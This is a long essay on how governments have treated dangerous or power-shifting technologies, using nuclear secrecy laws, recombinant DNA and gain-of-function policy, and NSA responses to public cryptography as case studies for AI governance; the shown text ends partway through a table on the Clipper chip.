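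| 5: materials | The Commission owned all fissionable material, present and future, and paid compensation for it | Researchers and doctors could borrow small amounts; miners could sell uranium ore under licence |
| 6: weapons | Only the state could authorise weapons, and the president had to approve production every year | Nothing, apart from research |
| 7: other uses | Every industrial use needed a licence, which the Commission could issue only after Congress had received a report and had 90 days to consider it | Research on equipment, and medical therapy, needed no licence |
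| 10: information | Data on weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power was secret unless the Commission released it | Scientists could exchange other findings |
| 11: patents | Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, with compensation, and banned new ones | Inventors could patent other uses, but could not enforce the patents against researchers |

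The rules on information were the most unusual. Most official secrets become secret when somebody classifies them, but information covered by section 10 was "restricted data" from the start and stayed so until an official decided to release it. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Anyone who disclosed it in order to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended that penalty. Inventors also had 60 days to report any discovery useful for weapons or fissionable material, unless they had already described it in a patent application.

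Congress made wartime secrecy permanent. The law continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. Yet Wellerstein found in his dissertation, *Knowledge and the Bomb*, that most of the project's scientists, administrators and officers had expected secrecy to be temporary.

The law's stated aims included "strengthening free competition in private enterprise", but it banned private ownership of the plants. It resolved this conflict by making defence the paramount objective. The law also reflected concern for public safety, since it required the Commission to take material back from borrowers who ignored its safety standards. But a government worried only about accidents would have had no need to revoke patents, and it would hardly have let the Commission, which made the bombs, inspect its own reactors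 until the 1970s.

Section 10 also forbade any exchange with other countries on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Together with the secrecy rules, this cut off Britain and Canada, which had contributed people and technology to the wartime project. Few members of Congress knew that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 to cooperate, so the break was partly an accident. Fear of leaks also contributed, after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in October 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation on weapons in 1958, when Britain already had a hydrogen bomb and the United States had much less to withhold.

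### What private firms got back in 1954

By 1954 the monopoly had lost much of its value. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949, and it and Britain were both building nuclear power stations. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to help friendly countries with peaceful nuclear technology, which the 1946 law forbade, and many in Congress wanted companies, instead of taxpayers, to pay for American reactors.

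In August 1954, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies build and own reactors (U.S. Congress, 1954). Companies needed construction permits and operating licences, and they could challenge the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions in hearings and in court. They could also patent civilian inventions more freely. The state kept the weapons and the secrecy rules, and until 1964 it also owned the nuclear fuel, which it leased to reactor operators.

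Even then the electricity companies hesitated, because an accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress capped their liability at $560 million per accident and promised that the government would pay most of it. The government would not have insured private nuclear power if it had feared it. Officials gave up their monopoly on nuclear power because they wanted private investment in it, but they kept control of nuclear weapons.

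### The offer to give up the bomb

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a State Department committee delivered in March 1946, proposed putting atomic energy under United Nations control. Congress was then writing a law to keep it in American hands. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee, and its consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb.

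The consultants thought that inspectors alone could never be sure of catching a country that cheated. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and bomb-capable plants. It would spread its facilities among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its soil. National governments could still run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. The consultants were wrong to believe that fuel could be treated this way. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a series of stages.

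Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, changed it substantially. In June 1946 he told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face swift punishment, and the great powers would lose their veto in atomic matters. Mining and refining would be left to private companies under inspection. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months and that the veto stay.

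The order of the stages was a serious obstacle, because either order left one side exposed if the other withdrew. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have learned where the Soviet mines and plants were, then withdrawn with its bombs intact and a list of targets. Under Gromyko's, the Soviet Union could have waited for the United States to destroy its bombs, then continued its own programme. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to the more general problem that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival.

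They conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials saw little need for a deal because they expected their monopoly to last for years. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium ore, although two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. When the UN commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

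The offer is some evidence against the takeover view, but not strong evidence. Influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, which a crude theory of power-hungry states would not predict. But by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and American bomb production never stopped. Even the generous version of the offer would have kept dangerous production in public hands, moving the monopoly from one government to an international agency.

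The United States also tried, without other countries' consent, to keep them from getting the bomb. It secretly tried to corner the world's supply of high-grade uranium. Some generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. The government never attacked, partly because the American public was tired of war.

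### A company that invented something secret

Officials wrote the secrecy rules on the assumption that nuclear secrets would come from government laboratories. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Physics Today's review of Wellerstein's book, describes how businesses began to work on uranium-enrichment centrifuges and laser fusion in the 1960s, which involved some of the state's most closely guarded secrets.

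Keith Brueckner, a physicist in San Diego, was one of those who did. Fusion releases energy by forcing light atoms together, as the Sun does. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission sent Brueckner to a conference in the Soviet Union, where researchers were trying to heat fuel with lasers. Brueckner's calculations suggested that a laser could also crush a small pellet of fuel until it ignited. The businessman Keeve "Kip" Siegel agreed to back the idea through the company KMS Industries.

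The hydrogen bomb also worked by compressing its fuel, which Brueckner knew from consulting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. When he told the government about the work in October 1969, officials ordered the two men to stop. They later threatened Brueckner with jail, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a talk by Wellerstein. The Atomic Energy Commission (1970) stated in an internal note that the rules on Restricted Data applied to all American citizens, whether or not the government sponsored their work.

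The ban ended when Glenn Seaborg, then the Commission's chairman, let KMS go ahead under secrecy rules. The company hired about 40 scientists in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In May 1972 the Commission allowed John Nuckolls, a physicist at its Livermore laboratory, to speak publicly about laser fusion, which Livermore had been working on in secret since about 1960. Nuckolls published the basic method that September. KMS lost most of its head start, and Brueckner was upset to read things that the rules had kept out of his own papers.

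This sequence suggests that officials cared about more than the spread of weapons. If the idea was too dangerous for a company to discuss, it is hard to see why a government laboratory could publish it three years later. The Commission may have decided that the basic method was safe to release, or wanted to protect its own laboratory's claim to the discovery. In either case, the state controlled when the idea was published, and its own scientists benefited.

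Brueckner later took a milder view. In a 2008 interview with Wellerstein, *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, he described the Commission as strict but fair and said it had delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that the letters from the time give a less friendly impression. The letters are probably better evidence, because Brueckner was looking back nearly forty years and had gone on working with the government laboratories.

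However, secrecy didn't destroy a working industry. KMS announced in 1974 that it had produced fusion neutrons, but its early estimate of the laser energy needed for ignition was too low by a factor of about a thousand. Siegel had a fatal stroke in 1975 while asking a congressional committee for support. The company survived as a government contractor. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, found that KMS had fully met the terms of its 1976 and 1977 contracts and made unique contributions to the manufacture of fuel targets. The state never owned KMS, but it decided when the company could work and what it could say, and later became its customer.

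The government also classified the work of private developers other than KMS. The Federation of American Scientists also lists SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, and at least one similar technology. In a 1972 notice, the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" who had demonstrated a new way to separate isotopes to report it and receive guidance on secrecy.

### A magazine that printed the secret

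In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy did more to keep weapons policy out of public debate than to protect the weapons. He said all his facts came from unclassified sources. The government replied that the article still contained Restricted Data, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts.

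In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), federal judge Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but thought a mistaken ruling in its favour could help bring about a nuclear war. According to Christianson's *U.S. v. The Progressive*, no American court had issued such an injunction before.

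The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the case on 1 October, so no higher court ruled on whether the state can own an idea that someone has worked out from public sources. Christianson attributes the retreat to the prospect of a huge and unpopular lawsuit against the press. The letter probably mattered at least as much, since an injunction couldn't keep secret what had already been published.

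Officials became more cautious afterwards. In 2015 the Department of Energy objected to passages in a physicist's memoir of the hydrogen bomb project, but the physicist published it anyway. The department's reviewers did not try to stop the book, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), and the dispute made it a bestseller in its field.

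The two cases suggest that the government's monopoly was stronger over materials and equipment than over ideas. Officials could stop KMS with an order because it needed expensive lasers, investors and cleared staff, while Morland needed only a library and a publisher. Only plutonium stayed under control, although the 1946 law treated plutonium and ideas in much the same way.

### Takeover at home, denial abroad

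The American record fits the takeover view better than the blocking view. The US government built the technology and kept the dangerous part for itself. When private citizens' work came close to that part, the government classified the work or hired them. It treated other countries much more harshly. It cut off an ally, and some of its generals wanted to bomb a rival. Foreign governments got better terms after they had their own bombs. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar argument that the superpowers could agree on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, only after each had become vulnerable to the other.

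Nuclear technology is a poor test, though, of what a state does with a technology that belongs to somebody else. The American government had been paying for nuclear research since the $6,000 grant, so in 1946 there was hardly any private industry to seize. Brueckner's research on laser fusion also began with government support. Scarce fuel and enormous plants made a monopoly unusually easy to enforce. And the programme began during a world war. Congress kept the controls in peacetime, but confirming an existing monopoly is much easier than creating one.

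Zaidi and Dafoe add that the early nuclear age is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise readers to learn from how officials formed beliefs and made choices, and to put less weight on the outcome.

The differences in ownership matter most when comparing nuclear technology with AI. Private companies lead AI development, and AI already earns money across the economy, whereas nuclear energy had no clear commercial value in the 1940s. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also contrasted nuclear technology with AI research, which they described as broadly held and public. That contrast has since weakened because the leading AI companies now disclose much less about their models.

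Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is a much less reliable guide to which institutions to copy. Several of the works compare advanced computer chips to uranium because both are physical goods that officials can count, but chips give off no detectable radiation, and controlling them doesn't stop a leaked model from spreading. We therefore can't conclude from the nuclear record that governments will nationalise AI companies, though it gives some reason to expect officials to claim authority over private work once they believe it is militarily important.

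Better evidence could come from cases in which private developers used their own money and ordinary materials in peacetime, and officials then concluded that the result could shift military power. SILEX is a fairly close example, in which the government imposed secrecy without taking ownership. Such cases would strongly support the takeover view if governments usually went beyond secrecy, and would seriously weaken it if governments usually left the technologies alone even after recognising their importance.

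Countries that gave up nuclear weapons are a possible test of the blocking view. South Africa dismantled its six weapons around 1990, shortly before its white minority government handed over power. President F. W. de Klerk attributed the decision to the end of the Soviet threat, while critics suspected that the government did not want a black majority government to inherit the weapons. If cabinet records supported the critics, it would mean that rulers gave up even nuclear weapons because of who might hold office next.

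## Danger or threat to power? Evidence from biotechnology

Nuclear weapons can kill huge numbers of people and also make a state powerful, so it's hard to tell from their history which of the two led officials to control them. Danger and power are much easier to separate in biotechnology, because a modified microbe or maize plant might harm people or wildlife, but it wouldn't help an opposition party win an election or let a company defy the state.

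If governments mainly fear for their power, we should therefore expect them to leave most of biotechnology alone, except for biological weapons, which could matter in a war. If they respond to danger and distrust, we should expect them to restrict biotechnology after accidents and scares, then relax the rules if the work turns out to be safe.

### A pause that no government ordered

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join the pieces. They could put a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, to make as many copies of the gene as they liked. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had done this with a gene for antibiotic resistance, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,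 1973-1980*.

The bacterium they used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that an altered strain might escape, infect people and pass its new genes to other bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

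About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes scientists who feared outside control as well as accidents. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over their rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day they agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. Two of those opponents, Stanley Cohen and James Watson, had signed the letter asking for the pause.

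The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules a day later and issued full guidelines in July 1976. For each type of experiment, the guidelines specified how secure the laboratory had to be (P1 to P4) and how weak the bacteria had to be (EK1 to EK3).

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
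| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in rather than out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | An altered strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
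| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

NIH could enforce these rules by withholding grants, but it had no such hold over companies that paid for their own research.

### The citizens of Cambridge

Sixteen journalists attended the Asilomar meeting, and the publicity made people more afraid. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that scare headlines had followed the meeting and that critics questioned whether biologists should police themselves. One critic compared the biologists to arsonists who had set up their own fire brigade.

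In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard's plan for a special laboratory brought the dispute before the city council. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the university's delegation to avoid abbreviations because "we don't understand your alphabet", according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). In July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 laboratories, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* recounts. The council later extended the moratorium while a citizens' review board studied the question.

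None of the board's members had experience in biological research. They included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. In December they agreed that the research should go ahead under NIH's guidelines, with some local additions. The council adopted their proposals in February 1977, after rejecting Vellucci's amendment to ban the research completely, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

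The council adopted much the same safeguards that NIH had already written. The main difference was that people with no stake in the experiments had examined them, which suggests that distrust of the scientists mattered more than the safeguards themselves. Local politics probably played a part too, although recombinant bacteria didn't threaten any councillor's seat. Vellucci had been quarrelling with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park.

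The new rules did not drive the industry away. In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The biotechnology company Biogen opened laboratories in the city soon afterwards.

### What changed minds

Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories. The commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. According to Time magazine, the legislation would probably cover company laboratories too. No such bill became law.

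New findings were one reason. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed no serious risk of becoming a dangerous gut germ. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the bills were advancing just as some of those who had first raised the alarm decided the research could be safe.

Scientists and universities also lobbied hard. Harvard wanted federal rules that would override local ones, and it withdrew support for a House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that a senior congressman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement. Meanwhile, the benefits were becoming easier to see because researchers had transferred the rat gene for insulin into bacteria.

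Lobbying may explain why Congress gave up, but it explains less well why people who had called for the pause changed their minds. The new findings probably mattered more to them, although they also wanted to get on with their work. NIH did not substantially relax its guidelines until the end of 1978, when researchers had worked for several years without any of the feared accidents. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing the guidelines altogether. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards but reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research.

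The American government's treatment of inventors also suggests that it did not see biotechnology as a threat to its power. In 1946 Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons, but in 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium that General Electric scientist Ananda Chakrabarty had altered to break down oil. Private companies went on to build the industry, and the government never tried to monopolise it.

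### Europe's modified crops

Genetic technology had ranked near the top for "unknown" risk in Paul Slovic's surveys, and a food scandal added to Europeans' worries. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". Ships carrying genetically modified American soybeans began arriving in Europe that autumn. The beans had nothing to do with the disease, but Europeans now had good reason to doubt officials who told them a food was safe.

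The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed a halt. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay, and that six countries' bans on individual crops were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

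Danger is a poor explanation for the moratorium, because American regulators had much the same evidence and let farmers plant the crops. The EU also kept importing large amounts of modified soy for animal feed. Protecting the environment could justify some of the difference between its treatment of planting and imports, since imported soy meal can't spread pollen. But allowing imports also suited livestock farmers, who needed cheap feed, and few shoppers objected, because meat from animals fed modified soy needs no label. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the cultivation of an approved crop without showing that it is dangerous.

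In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the same strict law applied to plants from newer gene-editing methods, which can make small changes without adding foreign DNA. Lawmakers agreed to loosen the rules in December 2025 and adopted the new regulation on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the two categories:

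- **Category 1** plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They are exempt from most of the old rules, but seed bags must carry a label.
- **Category 2** plants have more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment and approval, and countries can ban their cultivation.

The European Commission gives 17 July 2028 as the date when the new rules will start to apply.

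The details of the law reflect public attitudes. Organic farmers can't use plants from either category, although the law treats category 1 plants as equivalent to ordinary ones. The Commission must also report on what producers and consumers think of the organic ban. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however small the genetic change. Those traits have environmental effects of their own, but they also made the first modified crops unpopular.

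The reform did raise a question of power, but over companies' power over farmers. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that lawmakers allowed patents on the new plants and added safeguards against market concentration, including farmers' right to save and replant seed. Opponents thought this was inadequate. In a statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), they accused Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders.

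### Research that could start a pandemic

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more transmissible or harmful in order to study it. The resulting pathogen could kill far more people than any modified crop and might be useful as a weapon, so one might expect governments to treat this research as they treated nuclear secrets.

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had helped fund both. In December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in the research, which lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The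 Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending off his paper, then granted it, and both papers were published in full.

The American government had been much stricter with the physicist Keith Brueckner, ordering him to stop private work on laser fusion. If danger alone determined secrecy, the flu papers would have warranted at least as much secrecy as his work. Power may explain the difference. Nuclear secrets gave the United States a military advantage it could hope to keep, while a pandemic virus would probably spread to the country that released it.

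American policy changed more after laboratory accidents in 2014 that did not involve gain-of-function research. A laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. Another CDC laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus. In October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after creating a process for reviewing risky proposals one by one.

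A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, which took them more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review any proposal that might fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

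The ban also covers mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody has made one yet, so this part of the ban is precautionary.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier policies focused on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy can apply to any pathogen. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, believes it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign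 collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training.

The ban is hard to explain as an attempt to keep private developers weak, because it applies to the government's own laboratories, while a company that takes no federal money can still legally do the research. Officials say they need a new law to stop privately funded work. They can attach conditions to grants without one, which is probably why the restrictions began with grants.

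Rivalry with other countries did influence the policy, which prohibits funding for any life-science research, however harmless, in a "country of concern". Huxiu reports that China is one of these countries. Projects critical to national security can also get a review within 30 days instead of the usual 90, though they still have to pass it.

The 2025 order followed a change of president and years of suspicion that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory, a claim scientists still dispute. Unlike the 2014 pause, it did not follow a new laboratory accident, so distrust seems to have mattered more than any new evidence of danger.

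### The Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it on the day it opened for signature and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

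The Soviet state had previously suppressed genetics. In 1948 it adopted as official doctrine the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the existence of genes, and genetics began to recover only in the 1960s. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, then helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Two of the five Soviet scientists at Asilomar came from the institute Ovchinnikov directed. According to Fredrickson, a spokesman for the delegation told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The delegates may have known nothing about the weapons work.

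In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the biological weapons programme continued until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak and ordered an end to the programme.

In the early 1980s, after the accident, the Soviet government moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. A government mainly worried about public safety would have ended the work. The Soviet government also didn't have to answer to frightened voters, who had pushed other governments to act. Its conduct fits the takeover view much better, since it kept a dangerous technology for military use while supporting a treaty that restrained its rivals.

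But concern for military power can also lead a government to give up such weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and some of its officials feared that germ weapons would give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet officials assumed the American renunciation was a trick. If he was right, they were responding to a threat that no longer existed.

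### How much each motive explains

Outside the military cases, distrust best explains when governments tightened the rules. Europe halted approvals of modified crops after officials had been wrong about the safety of beef, and Cambridge stopped experiments that no one had shown to be harmful. Evidence about danger did more to loosen the rules than to tighten them, but how quickly it worked depended on who presented it. Cambridge accepted the scientists' case within months, after ordinary residents had examined it, while the EU took more than two decades to relax its rules, and only for some plants.

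Fear of losing office explains very little about how governments have responded to biotechnology. But biotechnology has given them few reasons for such fear, so this record can't show how they would treat a technology that endangered both the public and their own position. It also contains little evidence about secrecy, because most of the civilian researchers worked openly. He Jiankui, who secretly edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, was an exception.

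A harmless biotechnology that weakened the state would be a better test. One example would be a cheap, safe product that made police DNA databases useless. If governments banned it before the public showed any concern, that would be strong evidence that they protect their power even when nobody is in danger. If they left it alone, that would cast serious doubt on the theory that they resist whatever threatens them.

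The American review board could provide evidence sooner, because it must publish its recommendations every year. If it allows defence laboratories to do work that it forbids at equally careful universities, safety can't be the only motive. But the board can leave out information that would compromise national security, so the most relevant decisions may never appear in its reports.

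## Can a state control what is easily copied? Evidence from cryptography and the internet

Howard Morland could work out how a hydrogen bomb works, but he couldn't have built one, because the US government still controlled the plutonium. Governments have no comparable material to control in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. A cipher is mathematics. Anyone who understands it can write it as a computer program, and copying a program costs almost nothing.

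States still have good reason to care who uses strong ciphers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and interception becomes harder when everyone has a strong cipher. This weakens the state, but not usually the people in office, because voters don't remove them for intercepting fewer messages. The political replacement effect therefore explains little about how governments treat cryptography. Cryptography is a hard test for the takeover view, though, because few technologies are more difficult to monopolise.

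### Why public keys worried the NSA

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which suited embassies with couriers but not strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this problem, public-key encryption, in which each person publishes one key and keeps another private. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which does this with powers and remainders. Suppose Bob publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 private. To send Bob the number 4, Alice cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Bob raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper can work out the 7 by splitting 33 into its factors, 3 and 11. But if the factors have hundreds of digits each, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find them.

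*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives the government's reasons for concern about published cryptography research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA couldn't break, or notice how weak their existing ones were. Published research might also expose American codes, which stay in use for decades. Some equipment in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines meant to last until 2030.

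But companies were starting to send valuable data over networks and needed protection from fraud and sabotage, so keeping good ciphers from them could also damage national security. Hellman's group at Stanford took this side, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in *Keeping Secrets*.

### From a warning letter to voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting several cryptography papers at its upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The institute held the symposium as planned that October at Cornell University, where, according to Stanford CIS, Hellman and two students had work on the programme. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action,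 and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

If the committee was right, the letter is poor evidence of what the government wanted. The secrecy orders of 1978 are better evidence because they were official. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to tell nobody about it except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order covering a cheap voice scrambler. After newspapers reported protests against the orders, officials lifted Davida's in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

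Davida's order lasted about two months, while the laser-fusion company KMS had to work under nuclear secrecy rules for years. One likely reason is that Congress had made nuclear information secret from the moment it was created but had passed no such law for ciphers in general, so the NSA had to use patent and export laws. A secrecy order could stop an inventor who applied for a patent, but not one who published first.

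The agency next tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would harm national security. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the NSA offered to fund all unclassified cryptographic research itself, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would fund the work. The foundation supported Adleman and Rivest, but Adleman's grant required him to wait up to 60 days before releasing any result that might need classification, so that officials could review it.

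A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer then considered whether authors should have to show their papers to the agency. The group rejected a requirement, partly because it felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It instead proposed a voluntary system in which authors could send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and could ignore any changes the agency asked for. Davida, a member of the group, voted against even this because it might become compulsory.

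The fear proved unfounded at least up to 1996, when the system was still voluntary. In the system's first couple of years, the NSA saw about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved accepted the outcome. Perhaps few papers were dangerous, or perhaps researchers didn't submit the most sensitive ones. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, argued that the system had failed.

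The NSA had more influence over the ciphers that companies bought. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), based on an IBM design, for its own unclassified data. The standard cut the key length from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56, and each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try. Other changes that the NSA suggested seem to have made the cipher stronger, and a congressional review concluded that IBM had made its changes freely. Banks and other businesses adopted DES because it was a stable, certified standard, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

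### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. The government worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps and persuaded AT&T to use an NSA chip called Clipper instead. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. The White House announced the plan in April 1993.

Clipper relied on key escrow, meaning that the government kept a copy of the keys. Two telephones first agreed on an 80-bit session key for the call. The chip then sent a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which had three parts:

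| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Told police which chip had made the call |
| Session key, locked with that chip's own key | 80 bits | Let police decode the call |
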